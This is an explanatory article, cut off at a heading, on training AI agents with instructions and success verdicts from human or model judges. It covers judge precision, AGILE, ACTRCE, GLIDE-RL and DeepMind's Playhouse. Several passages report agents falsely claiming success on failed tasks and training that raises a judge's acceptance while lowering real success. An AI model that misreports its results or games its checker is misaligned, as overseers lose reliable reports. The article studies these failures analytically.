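# Training agents on instructions and success judgements from a human or model instructor

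## How an instructor's orders and verdicts become training data

A computer agent is a program that works on a task by acting. It receives an image of a web page, a game or a room, outputs a click, a keystroke or a movement, and repeats this with each new image until it stops or runs out of time. Most current agents run on a language model or on a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. These models learn a lot about shops and kitchens from text and pictures, but they gain little skill at acting in them, so developers have to train that skill separately.

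For a long time, researchers had two main ways to train agents. They could record people performing tasks and train the agent to copy the recordings, which takes a lot of human time. Or they could use reinforcement learning, where the agent practises and a hand-written program gives each try a number, called the reward. Almost every new task needs a new program. In a third way, an instructor tells the agent in words what to do, the agent tries, and a judge decides whether it worked. The tries that pass become training data. The instructor and judge can each be a person or a model, and one person or model can do both jobs. Researchers have trained agents this way on robots and in simulated houses, web browsers, video games and desktop software.

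### One order, from instruction to training

Suppose an agent on a shopping site is given the order "Add the blue two-litre kettle to the cart". Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, use a similar task to motivate their system for training web-browsing agents, and this example follows their set-up.

1. **Instruct.** A vision-language model writes the order. It works from the name of the website or from a few screenshots, because a sensible order depends on what the site can do.
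2. **Attempt.** The agent receives a screenshot with a number on every link and text box. It outputs a line or two of reasoning and then an action, such as typing "blue kettle" into box 1. It has at most ten steps.
3. **Judge.** Another prompted model receives the order, the last three screenshots and the agent's closing answer. It outputs 1 for success or 0 for failure.
4. **Filter.** The developers keep the attempts with a 1.
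5. **Train.** They adjust the agent so that the reasoning and actions in the kept attempts become more probable, then send it out on new orders.

The agent's own closing answer would be a poor substitute for step 3. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined thousands of attempts by agents in environments that recorded the true result. In some parts of tau2-bench, a test set for tool-using agents, the agents claimed success in 45–48% of their failures. In the telecom part, they did so in 3%. The rate varies greatly between settings, and nobody can know in advance whether it will be high or low in theirs.

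The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Given an instruction $c$ and the history $h_t$ of everything the agent has observed and done so far, the policy assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, c)$ to each possible next action $a_t$, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers in the model that training changes. An *attempt*, written $\tau$, is one complete run at one instruction. The *reward* is the number assigned to an attempt, which in the kettle example is the judge's 0 or 1.

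Developers want an agent that does what real users ask, to those users' satisfaction. During training, though, nobody has the list of requests that users will make after release, and no user is present to judge the result, such as whether the right kettle is in the cart. Zhou and colleagues treat the true distribution of tasks $\mathcal{C}$ and the true reward $R$ as hidden, and use the instructor $\hat{\mathcal{C}}$ and the judge $\hat{R}$ as stand-ins. The agent trains on these stand-ins. The developers keep human-written tasks, with success checks by people or by programs, for a final test of whether the agent's gains carry over.

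### What imitating the accepted attempts optimises

The simplest version of step 5 is filtered behaviour cloning: train the agent to imitate the accepted attempts and ignore the others. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of attempts with $\hat{R}(\tau)=1$. The loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, c)\Big].$$

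This is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions. An action adds 0.69 to the sum if the policy gives it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Training therefore adjusts the policy most for actions that appear in accepted attempts but to which the policy still gives a low probability. *Agent Q* (2024), on web agents, and *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), on command-line agents, use essentially this formula.

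Every action in an accepted attempt gets the same credit. If the agent opened a red kettle's page, went back, found the blue one and put it in the cart, the judge outputs a 1 and the detour goes into the dataset with the rest. The hope is that across many attempts, useful actions appear among successes more often than useless ones.

The connection to reinforcement learning is closer than the word "imitate" suggests. Let $\rho(\theta)$ be the expected reward, which for a 0/1 reward is just the probability that the judge accepts an attempt. The probability of a whole attempt is a product of two kinds of factor: the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. Only the first kind depends on $\theta$. The direction in which $\theta$ should move to raise the expected reward is therefore

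$$\nabla \rho = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\hat{R}(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, c)\Big].$$

Rejected attempts have $\hat{R}=0$ and drop out. What remains is the acceptance rate $\rho$ times the average over accepted attempts alone, and that average is exactly $-\nabla\mathcal{L}$. Hence

$$-\nabla \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\rho}\,\nabla \rho.$$

Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that a training step on accepted attempts points in the same direction as a reinforcement learning step and differs only in length. Russo also points out that an agent that gathers new attempts after every training step is running REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

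The identity holds only for attempts made by the current policy, a condition that practical systems rarely meet. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), for example, ran filtered behaviour cloning on a robot in 20 rounds of 20 attempts, with 500 training steps per round, and mixed in the successes of all earlier rounds and the original human demonstrations. After the first of those 500 steps, the policy is no longer the one that made the attempts. According to Russo, the remaining steps pull the policy towards a fixed target, the old policy conditioned on success, in which each action's old probability is multiplied by its chance of success divided by the average chance in that situation. Reaching this target exactly can never lower the success rate, but it may not raise it much. If an agent picks evenly between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time,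 imitating its successes raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, while always picking the better option would give 50.5%.

When the attempts come from another policy, such as a teacher's, a weaker relation holds. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025), building on earlier work, shows that training on filtered data raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound follows from the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$, where $u$ is the new policy's probability of an attempt divided by that of the policy that produced it. The bound is tight where the two policies agree and loosens as they differ more.

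This mathematics concerns the verdict, $\hat{R}$, and would hold even if the judge were accepting the wrong kettle. Russo also works out the gain in *real* success from imitating attempts that pass a stand-in test. To first order, this gain is proportional to the correlation, across the actions open to the agent, between how much an action raises the chance of acceptance and how much it raises the chance of success. If the correlation is negative, training lowers the agent's real success rate while raising its acceptance rate.

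### Other uses of a verdict

Filtering, which only keeps or discards attempts, is the crudest way to use a verdict. If the judge gives graded scores, training can use *weighting by score*, which multiplies each attempt's term in the loss by its score. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats ordinary fine-tuning as the special case where every kept attempt has weight 1. Training on *preference pairs* takes a better and a worse attempt at the same instruction and makes the better one more probable relative to the other. In *group comparison*, whose best-known form is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the agent attempts one instruction several times, and each attempt gets a credit equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

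If the judge accepts two of eight attempts at the kettle order, GRPO gives those two a credit of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6, so the model now learns from the failures too. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that with 0/1 rewards this amounts to weighted imitation, with negative weights on the rejected attempts. In *Agent Q*, filtered imitation mostly did worse than methods that also learn from rejected attempts, in line with earlier findings on text generation. Some developers use both imitation and reinforcement learning. *CUA-Master* (2026), a system for desktop software, first fine-tunes on verified attempts, going back to the same starting model each round as the dataset grows, and then switches to reinforcement learning. All of these methods still depend on the judge's verdicts. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe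 that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including its mistakes.

### How dirty the dataset gets

A judge can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a failed attempt it accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of all *failures* it accepts. A false negative is a success it rejects, and the false negative rate is the share of all *successes* it rejects. Precision is the share of all *accepted* attempts that really succeeded. It is the measure to use for filtered behaviour cloning, because the accepted attempts are the dataset.

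Precision depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on the judge's two error rates. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of successes and 15% of failures, and the agent makes 2,000 attempts.

| Agent's true success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 85 of 100 | 285 of 1,900 | 23% |
| 20% | 340 of 400 | 240 of 1,600 | 59% |
| 60% | 1,020 of 1,200 | 120 of 800 | 89% |

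The same judge, with verdicts that are right 85% of the time, is used in every row, yet failures make up more than three-quarters of the weak agent's training data and about a tenth of the strong agent's. The weak agent fails so often that even the small share of failures the judge wrongly marks as successes outnumbers its real successes. With this judge, real successes make up half of the dataset only once the agent succeeds 15% of the time.

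Writing precision as odds (real successes per failure in the dataset) shows which error matters more:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{1-\text{false negative rate}}{\text{false positive rate}} \times \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the agent's success rate. For the agent at 5%, a judge that never rejected a success would lift precision only from 23% to 26%. Halving the false positive rate would lift it to 37%. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a collection of web-agent attempts with expert labels for testing judges, makes precision its main measure on similar grounds. A false positive puts a failure into the training set. A false negative wastes a good attempt, which costs time and money but teaches nothing false.

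Real judges sit at different points on this trade-off. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several on 292 attempts from *AgentRewardBench*, of which 32% were successes. Judges built by prompting language models accepted only 35–65% of the successes, with a precision of 77–89%. Kev-4B, a small model that outputs a probability of success, accepted 88% of the successes at its default threshold, with a precision of 65%, which works out to accepting about 22% of the failures. Raising the threshold would increase precision but reject more successes. At the default threshold's rates, precision would be only about 17% on an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, so a judge's precision on one agent's attempts is not a reliable guide to its precision on a weaker agent's.

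Papers most often report how often the judge agrees with people, but this figure is even less informative. Zhou and colleagues found that their judge disagreed with human annotators on 8.6% of individual attempts. For an agent that succeeds one time in five, the judge's precision could then be anywhere from 70%, if every disagreement is a false positive, to 100%, if every one is a false negative.

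A dataset with 77% failures is still useful if the judge's errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the attempt succeeded. The chance of acceptance is then a constant plus $(1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate})$ times the chance of success, as Gupta and Joshi set out. The constant has no gradient, so the training signal keeps its direction but is multiplied by 0.7 here. Filtered behaviour cloning then divides by the acceptance rate. For the agent that succeeds 5% of the time, that rate is 18.5%, so the average training step is 0.7/0.185, or 3.8 times the true gradient. With a perfect judge it would be 1/0.05, or 20 times. The agent learns the right thing at about a fifth of the speed, from much noisier data. But if the judge wrongly accepts attempts that end with a confident answer, its errors depend on something the agent does. Training can make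 the agent do it more, and repeated rounds can compound the effect.

### Bad instructions, wrong verdicts, bad demonstrations

The instructor's orders can themselves be bad. Zhou and colleagues found that their instructor, given only the name of the map site OpenStreetMap, asked the agent to look up current showtimes at a nearby cinema, which the site doesn't list. Every attempt at an impossible order fails, so the precision of whatever the judge accepts is zero. With the 15% false positive rate of the example, 2,000 attempts at such orders would add 300 failures to the dataset and no successes. Other bad orders are ones the agent can carry out but no user would ever give. The verdicts on these may all be correct, so the dataset looks clean even though it prepares the agent for the wrong work. This is another case of the gap between $\hat{\mathcal{C}}$ and $\mathcal{C}$.

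A wrong verdict mislabels an attempt at a good order. For example, the judge may output a 1 when the cart holds a one-litre kettle instead of the one ordered, or a 0 when the right kettle is in the cart but doesn't appear in the last three screenshots. Only the first error adds false data to the training set.

Some instructors also demonstrate the task for the agent to copy, and the demonstration can be bad. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes copying a teacher, in reinforcement learning terms, as giving every token of the teacher's output the same credit of 1, so the teacher's detours and lucky guesses count as much as its good moves. A teacher can also introduce a mistake that the agent would never have made, whereas a bad judge of the agent's own practice can only select among things the agent already does. Filtering the demonstrations removes visible failures but not clumsy successes.

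### Why anyone trusts a judge that cannot do the task

The method is worth using despite its many possible failures because judging a result is often easier than producing it. To get the kettle into the cart, the agent has to find the search box, pick the right product among near-duplicates, choose the size and press the right button, and an error at any step can make the attempt fail. The judge only has to look at a picture of the cart. Zhou and colleagues base their system on this difference. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) uses Gemini models as instructor and judge in video games, although an untuned Gemini Pro completes only 7% of the game tasks in the paper's tests. If judging were as hard as acting, a model that could reliably judge the kettle errand could also do it, and the developers would do better to have the agent copy that model.

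The alternatives also have practical drawbacks. Checking programs need access to the environment's internal state, which a live shopping site does not provide. Human verdicts take time. The user study by Zhou and colleagues, with 200 attempts per model, took five doctoral students around 40 hours in total.

The advantage holds for judging the final outcome, but much less for judging how the agent got there. An agent that puts the right kettle in the cart but also deletes a toaster already there may earn a 1 from a judge that sees only the last few screens. *To Jev or Not to Jev* tested whether judges could detect such unintended side effects, this time giving them the agent's sequence of steps. The judges built on language models scored between 27% and 34% on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of true cases found. Kev-4B, which had found more of the successes than any other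 judge, flagged no side effects at its default threshold.

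## Early systems that learned to recognise a completed instruction

Before general-purpose models could judge an agent's attempts, researchers training agents to follow language instructions had to build their own way to judge success. This was usually a program that read the environment's state and had a rule for every permitted sentence. From 2017 on, several groups tried to do without that program or to get more training out of it. They worked in small games and grid worlds, where they could still check the results.

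### An Atari agent that checks off its own instructions

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player scores the first points by reaching a key, which requires climbing down a ladder, jumping to a rope, crossing the room and climbing up again. Falling off a platform or touching a skull kills the player. An agent that starts with random moves almost never reaches the key, so it has no reward to learn from. Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017), in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the game for more than 200 million frames, and its score stayed at zero. They then gave the agent a list of English instructions for each room, beginning with "Climb down the ladder", and a small extra reward for completing each one.

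To detect completion, Kaplan and colleagues trained a separate network in advance. One half turns two frames of the game into a vector $u$ of ten numbers, and the other half turns a sentence into a vector $v$ of the same size. Training pushes the dot product $u \cdot v = \sum_i u_i v_i$ above zero if the frames fulfil the sentence and below zero if they don't. During play, a positive product counts as completion, and the agent receives its reward and the next instruction. They preferred the dot product to cosine similarity, which also divides by the lengths of the vectors, because a frame can fulfil several instructions at once. A character at the foot of the ladder may also be at the left side of the room, and matching the second sentence shouldn't lower its score on the first.

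The labels for this training still came from hand-written code, which located objects on the screen to work out which commands each stretch of play fulfilled. The researchers played through the game several times, producing 15,000 training frames. The judge therefore learned to reproduce the code's labels, but it also generalised to new places. After retraining without any frames from the second room, it still made almost no errors on a playthrough that included that room.

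After 10 million frames, the agent scored 500, while the best of seven published algorithms had scored 76 after the same amount of play. After 60 million, it scored 3,500, compared with 2,500 for the top entry on a public leaderboard. Kaplan and colleagues warn that the comparison is uneven because only their agent had instructions. Another group's agent, which had no instructions but earned a bonus for exploration, had reached 6,600 in its best run, after 100 million frames.

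An earlier trial of theirs, on the game Breakout, shows a different limit. An instruction can stop being useful even when the verdicts on it are correct. They rewarded an agent when a program judged that it was keeping the paddle under the ball. Early in training it scored more than three times as much as an agent without this reward, but much later it did worse. In later rounds the ball moves faster than the paddle can, so following it works less well.

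### AGILE: a judge trained on finished work

In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) tried to do without a program that labels whether an instruction has been completed. Their system, AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), learns to judge this from examples of completed instructions.

Their opening example is the instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks". Many different scenes fulfil it. An L of four blocks, three in a row and one beside the end, can lie in eight ways if mirror images count. Each fits into a five-by-five grid in 12 positions, which makes 96 finished Ls. Four unrelated blue blocks can stand in the remaining 21 cells in 5,985 ways, so there are about 575,000 *goal states*, the states in which the instruction is fulfilled. A judge that compares the scene with one stored picture would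 reject nearly all of them. A checking program would need separate code for Ls, circles, lines and every other shape in the language.

AGILE starts from a fixed dataset of instructions, each paired with a goal state. The examples show only the finished result, without the actions that led to it. The system then trains two networks together:

1. The agent receives an instruction $c$ and acts for 30 steps. Every state $s$ it passes through goes into a store, $\mathcal{B}$, together with the instruction.
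2. A *discriminator*, which serves as the judge, takes an instruction and a state and outputs a number $D_\phi(c,s)$ between 0 and 1. It trains to output 1 for pairs from the dataset of examples, $\mathcal{G}$, and 0 for pairs from the agent's store.
3. The agent gets a reward of 1 at every step where $D_\phi(c,s) > 0.5$, and 0 otherwise. It trains on these rewards with A3C.

The discriminator's loss is

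$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(c,s)\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[-\log(1-D_\phi(c,s))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(c,g)\sim\mathcal{G}}\big[-\log D_\phi(c,g)\big].$$

At first the agent wanders about and completes almost nothing, so the states it reaches are good examples of unfinished tasks, and nobody has to label failures. The idea comes from generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the agent's. That method compares both states and actions, whereas AGILE's discriminator receives only the state. It can therefore learn what a finished task looks like, but it doesn't judge how the agent gets there.

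### When real successes count as failures

The stand-in gets worse as the agent improves, because a competent agent fills the store with finished Ls and the loss counts each one as a failure.

The formula shows how strong this effect can be. Let $e(s)$ be how often a state appears among the examples for an instruction, and $b(s)$ how often it appears in the agent's store. The output that minimises the loss is

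$$D^*(s) = \frac{e(s)}{e(s)+b(s)}.$$

This calculation ignores the blue blocks and assumes that the examples are spread evenly over the 96 Ls. It also assumes that the agent has found one reliable way to build an L, always in the same corner, and that this finished L makes up half of its stored states. The ideal output for it is then $\frac{1/96}{1/96 + 1/2}$, or about 0.02. An ideal discriminator would therefore reject a perfect L because the agent builds it so often. The agent would lose its reward for building the L correctly and get worse, which would leave fewer finished Ls among its stored states and give the discriminator cleaner data again.

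To address this, Bahdanau and colleagues rank a batch of the agent's states by the discriminator's output and discard the highest-scoring ones as suspect. They use only the lowest share $\rho$, which they call the anticipated negative rate, as failures. With $\rho = 25\%$, a batch of 512 states leaves 128 to train on. In the example, where half of the states are finished Ls, discarding the top 75% removes them all if the discriminator ranks them highest.

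The same cut also removes half of the real failures, probably including the near misses the discriminator could learn most from, such as an L with one block out of place. A small $\rho$ therefore leaves it with too few hard cases, while a large one lets mislabelled successes back in. The right value also depends on how quickly the agent finishes. An agent that finishes after eight of its 30 steps and then stays put spends about 73% of the attempt in a goal state, and a $\rho$ of 25% is only just small enough to exclude those states. Bahdanau and colleagues recommend tuning the value for each task.

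In their experiments, agents trained with larger values of $\rho$ learned faster at first but began to get worse after 100 to 200 million steps. With $\rho$ at 25%, performance stayed stable. False positives grew when $\rho$ was too large, while false negatives stayed below 3% of the rewards throughout, which is not quite what the argument predicts. Perhaps the contradictory labels made the discriminator less able to distinguish finished jobs from unfinished ones, instead of making it stricter, but the paper doesn't settle this.

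### What AGILE could do in a block world

The experiments took place in GridLU, a five-by-five grid where the agent picks up and drops coloured shapes. The first task has 990 instructions in a formal language, each naming a spatial relation, such as a red circle directly above a blue square. For this task, Bahdanau and colleagues wrote a checking program as a basis for comparison.

AGILE's agent succeeded in 99.5% of attempts. Surprisingly, it also learned faster than the same algorithm trained on the program's true judgements of success, probably because of the discriminator's early errors. The discriminator's false positive rate was 20–50% in the first 20 million steps, so the agent received rewards long before it could complete a task, and the discriminator became stricter as it improved. An agent trained on the true judgements caught up, reaching 99.9%, once it was also trained to predict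 rewards from recent states. False positives on near misses can therefore help an agent early in training, even when they are unintended.

Most of these runs used networks whose structure mirrored the grammar of each instruction. A simpler network that reads the instruction as a string of symbols reached 97.5%. Performance was the same on instructions held out of training. However, the dataset had to be large for such a small world. Training on 8,000 examples gave a success rate of about 60%, and the best results required around 130,000.

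For the second task, Bahdanau and colleagues did not write a program to check the agent's work. The 36 instructions were to build arrangements such as a line, a circle or a "snake", and about 390 million states fulfil them. They trained the discriminator on 100,000 examples. People judged the final states of 200 attempts and accepted 58%. The agent succeeded in 92% of attempts with four blocks on the grid but only 24% with eight, where blocks of the wrong colour got in its way. The researchers had chosen the training run with the highest discriminator reward out of ten, so another ten runs might do worse on average.

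In the last test, Bahdanau and colleagues made all red squares immovable after training. An agent told to put a red square above a blue circle now had to move the circle instead. The instruction meant the same thing, but the agent's learned behaviour no longer worked, and its success rate on instructions that mention red squares fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the discriminator and let the agent practise in the changed environment with the discriminator's verdicts as its reward, without any new examples. The success rate rose to 69.3%, recovering little more than a third of the loss. A discriminator that judges only results can still provide useful rewards after the way to reach those results has changed, which a set of recorded demonstrations could not have done.

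### ACTRCE: describing what the agent did instead

AGILE happened to reward its agent generously early in training. *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to produce early rewards deliberately, from failed attempts. It builds on hindsight experience replay, a 2017 technique for training robots. If a robot arm is meant to push a puck to one point but pushes it to another, the technique stores the attempt as a success at reaching the second point.

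Hindsight relabelling, which replaces the original goal of an attempt with what the agent actually achieved, works when a few coordinates describe the goal. It works badly when the agent sees only pixels, since thousands of different images can show an agent standing at a torch, and none of them represents the general goal "reach the torch". Chan and colleagues used sentences as goals instead. When an attempt ended, a teacher described what the agent had achieved, and that description replaced the original instruction.

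One of their environments is a room from the shooting game Doom, with several objects in it. Suppose the order is "Go to the armor", and the agent ends up at a blue torch. The attempt then yields three pieces of training data, all with the same images and actions:

| Instruction stored with the attempt | Reward | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Go to the armor" | 0 | The original order |
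| "Go to blue torch" | 1 | A description of what the agent reached |
| "Go to the red pillar" | 0 | Another object in the room, which the agent did not reach |

The second row is accurate data because the room responded to the agent's movements and not to the instruction, so these movements do lead to the torch. The third row provides a negative example, which Chan and colleagues found that training also needed. The agent chose its actions under a different instruction, so Chan and colleagues needed an algorithm that can learn from actions chosen for other reasons. They used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each action in each situation.

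*ACTRCE* reports that in a room with seven objects, DQN alone succeeded in 8% of attempts, and DQN with relabelling in 80%. When the instruction named two objects to visit, the figures were 11.5% and 97%. Reading the words contributed to the 97%, since an agent that received an arbitrary code for each instruction instead succeeded only 24% of the time, presumably because nothing it learned about "torch" in one instruction carried over to the next. The agent that read the words succeeded in 83% of attempts on two-object instructions it had never seen. In an easier room with five objects, DQN alone succeeded 73% of the time, and relabelling raised this only to 83%. These results rest on two training runs per setting, so small differences mean little.

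The agent also needed the teacher only briefly. When the teacher gave descriptions for just the first 1% of training frames, the agent still reached 73% in the seven-object room. After a few relabelled successes, it apparently succeeds often enough to learn from the ordinary reward.

Even describing unwanted outcomes helped. In a grid world with six lava tiles and three coloured goals, the agent succeeded 63% of the time when the teacher gave descriptions only for reaching a goal. The success rate rose to 80% when the teacher also gave descriptions like "Reach red lava". Walking to lava on command requires the same navigation skills as walking to a goal.

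Chan and colleagues' teacher was a program with access to the game's internal state, so its descriptions were always true. They note that AGILE learns one of the two abilities such a teacher needs, which is deciding whether a state fits a sentence. The teacher must also produce a fitting sentence for any state, and later work on robots uses a vision-language model for this. A false description would do the same damage as a false positive. Relabelling also shifts the training tasks towards whatever the agent does, which may be far from what users ask.

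### What theory can promise about hindsight instructions

Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024), in *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*, asked how fast an agent can learn if descriptions are the only feedback it ever gets. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent sees a situation $s_t$ and an instruction $x_t$ and gives a response $y_t$, which may be a whole attempt. The teacher answers with an instruction that fits the response, drawn from a distribution $P(x \mid y_t, s_t)$. The agent never learns its score, which is the probability that the teacher would have described its response with the original instruction. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best possible responses:

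$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_{y} P(x_t \mid y, s_t) - P(x_t \mid y_t, s_t)\Big).$$

They first prove that, with $K$ possible responses, any learning algorithm has regret of at least $\sqrt{KT}/8$ in some world, with a probability of at least 9%. The proof uses a world with two instructions, A and B. The teacher describes every response as A or B with equal probability, except for one response that it calls A slightly more often. An agent told to do A has to find that response, and descriptions of the other responses don't help it do so. In the Doom room, three actions and 30 steps give about 200 trillion possible action sequences, so learning from descriptions is impractical unless the agent can exploit some similarity between responses.

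The second result assumes such similarity. It supposes that the teacher describes response $y$ in situation $s$ with instruction $x$ with probability $P(x \mid y, s) = f(x)^\top g(y,s)$, where $f$ and $g$ each output $d$ numbers. The function $g$ summarises a response in a situation, and $f$ summarises an instruction. The agent is given $g$ and has to learn $f$. Misra and colleagues' algorithm, LORIL, fits $f$ to the descriptions so far, then chooses the response with the highest estimated score plus a bonus, which is larger for responses unlike those already tried. They prove that its regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The bound also has a factor that depends on $d$ and on the range of candidates for $f$, but not on the number of possible responses.

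These assumptions are strong, because the agent has to start with the right summary of its own behaviour and the true $f$ has to be among the candidates it considers. Finding the best response can also take too much computation when there are trillions of possible responses. In two small experiments, LORIL had 12.3% less regret than the next best method on artificial data that met the assumptions, and 4.8% less when picking the image that fits a sentence, a task that did not meet them.

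The definition of success is the more important limit for training agents. In Misra and colleagues' theory, a response is good if the teacher would describe it with the given instruction. If the teacher always calls pillars torches, an agent that learns to walk to pillars when told to go to a torch counts as successful, and the guarantee covers it. Even a truthful teacher can skew the result. Suppose the instruction is "Go to the torch", and the teacher usually mentions the colour of a blue torch but not of a red one. Going to the red torch then ranks higher under the theory, although going to either torch fulfils the instruction. The theorem covers learning from a teacher's random choice of words, but it does not address systematic mistakes.

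### GLIDE-RL: tasks that another agent has just performed

In ACTRCE, the instructions come from a fixed list, regardless of the agent's progress. *GLIDE-RL* (Kharyal, Gottipati and colleagues, 2024) adapts the difficulty to the agent's progress by using three roles. The *student* is the agent being trained. The *teacher* is a second agent that acts in the same environment and never uses words. The *instructor* puts what the teacher did into words, gives this to the student as an instruction, and judges whether the student has done the same.

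A round begins with the teacher moving through a set of rooms and ending up, for example, in front of a red ball. The instructor records this event and turns it into the instruction "go to the red ball". The environment then returns to its starting state, and the student receives the instruction. In the version with four teachers, the student earns 3 points if it succeeds. The teacher earns 6 if the student fails and loses 2 if the student succeeds, which rewards the teacher for finding tasks just beyond the student's ability. The teacher also loses 8 if it causes no event, and gets a bonus for events that have been rare so far.

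Every event the teacher sets as a goal is possible, because the teacher has just brought it about from the same starting position. This avoids impossible tasks such as the one a language model set when it requested cinema showtimes from a map site. When the student fails to bring about an event, it trains to imitate the teacher's actions.

Putting instructions into words brings back some of the risk of rewarding the wrong behaviour. Kharyal and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 write 50 versions of each instruction, and the sample they print for standing in front of the red ball is "lift up the crimson ball", which is a different task. The check still tests for the original event, so a student told to lift the ball is rewarded for walking up to it. They don't report how many of the versions change the task in this way.

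The tests used the hardest level of BabyAI, a grid world with nine rooms. The student had 115 steps to reproduce, in order, a series of events that a randomly moving agent had caused in 1,000 steps. The student did poorly with teachers that moved at random and didn't adapt to it. It did no better with adaptive teachers but no imitation. Kharyal and colleagues also trained a student directly on the test tasks without a teacher, and it too did poorly. The full system succeeded about 40% of the time with wordings it had never seen, slightly less often than a student that had trained on all of them.

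They compared one, two and four teachers, with five training runs each. Students trained by more teachers performed better, but four teachers were only slightly better than two, and they expect little benefit from adding more. They attribute the improvement to more varied tasks. Once the student has mastered an event set by one teacher, another teacher loses points by setting it again, so each teacher has a reason to find something new. They had seen such an effect in earlier work with simpler environments, but they didn't measure how much the teachers' tasks differed in this study.

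## People as instructors and judges in a simulated house

Researchers had previously taken their agents' instructions from lists, formal languages and programs. Between 2020 and 2022, a team at the AI company DeepMind instead had people make up instructions on the spot for an agent in a simulated house. People also judged how well the agent carried them out.

### A game for two players

In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, Abramson, Ahuja, Barr and colleagues (2020) set the game in an L-shaped room full of toys and furniture. Two players each control a virtual robot that can walk around and pick things up, and they can type messages to each other. The instructor, called the *setter*, receives a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", sometimes with a further condition, such as referring to objects by colour. The setter explores the room and types an instruction that fits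 the prompt, and the *solver* tries to carry it out. The setter presses a key to end the *episode* (one recorded session) once satisfied or certain that the solver can't succeed. Otherwise it ends after two minutes.

The prompts were a compromise between free play, in which people might have fallen back on a few favourite tasks, and a full script, which would have required the researchers to foresee every instruction worth giving. With 24 prompts and up to ten optional conditions, the setters typed 320,144 different instructions in 610,608 episodes. The players were contractors paid by the hour, who switched roles every half hour and changed partners every hour.

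Some of their instructions would have been hard for a program to check. One setter, looking at a red toy aeroplane, typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver lifted a blue keyboard, which was also next to the table. The team counts this as a success because the keyboard matched the instruction, but a program that tested for the aeroplane would have marked it as a failure.

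The following year, the team moved the game to the Playhouse, which has several rooms. Episodes there lasted five minutes and contained about four instructions. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja, Brussee and colleagues, 2021) reports roughly 310,000 of these episodes, totalling nearly three years of play.

### Copying people before asking for verdicts

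The team could have let an untrained agent practise and asked people to judge it. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* argues that this would waste most of the judges' time. If the agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a judge has to watch about 1,000 attempts to see one success, and nearly all the verdicts are the same. The information that a verdict carries about the agent's behaviour cannot exceed the verdict's entropy,

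$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the success rate. At one success in 1,000, this is about 0.01 bits per verdict. At one in five, it is 0.72 bits, and at one in two, a full bit.

The agent therefore began by copying the human solvers through behavioural cloning, which is filtered behavioural cloning without the filter. A filter would have removed few episodes, since raters accepted more than 90% of the human ones. However, the agent also learned from people's clumsiness and lapses of attention, because this training copies mistakes as well as skilled actions.

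Copying alone didn't work well. The team tested several versions of the agent by replaying a human setter's recorded instructions and having people judge the resulting videos.

| Solver in the recorded test | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Agent trained by imitation only | 20% |
| The same, with extra training in matching images to words | 37% |
| The same, with practice on instructions from an agent | 47% |
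| The same, with human instructions replayed in half of the practice | 57% |
| People | over 90% |

In the practice episodes, the agent played both setter and solver. As setter it made up instructions, and as solver it received rewards from a discriminator, similar to AGILE's, that learned to distinguish human episodes from the agent's. Early in training, the agent's instructions were often impossible to carry out, so the team replayed human instructions in half of these episodes.

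For the Playhouse, the team dropped the discriminator and relied on more data and a better network. The resulting agent, MIA (Multimodal Interactive Agent), succeeded in over 70% of its live interactions with people, or 75% of the human rate. (The paper's abstract words this as success 75% of the time.)

The team also wrote programs to judge a few simple tasks but found the programs unreliable. The programmer has to decide in advance how high an object must rise to count as lifted, and whether "cyan" is acceptable when the expected answer is "blue". Correcting a program that judged counting questions changed the measured score by up to 30%. The team used these programs only for testing and used human judgements for the next stage of training.

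### What the raters marked

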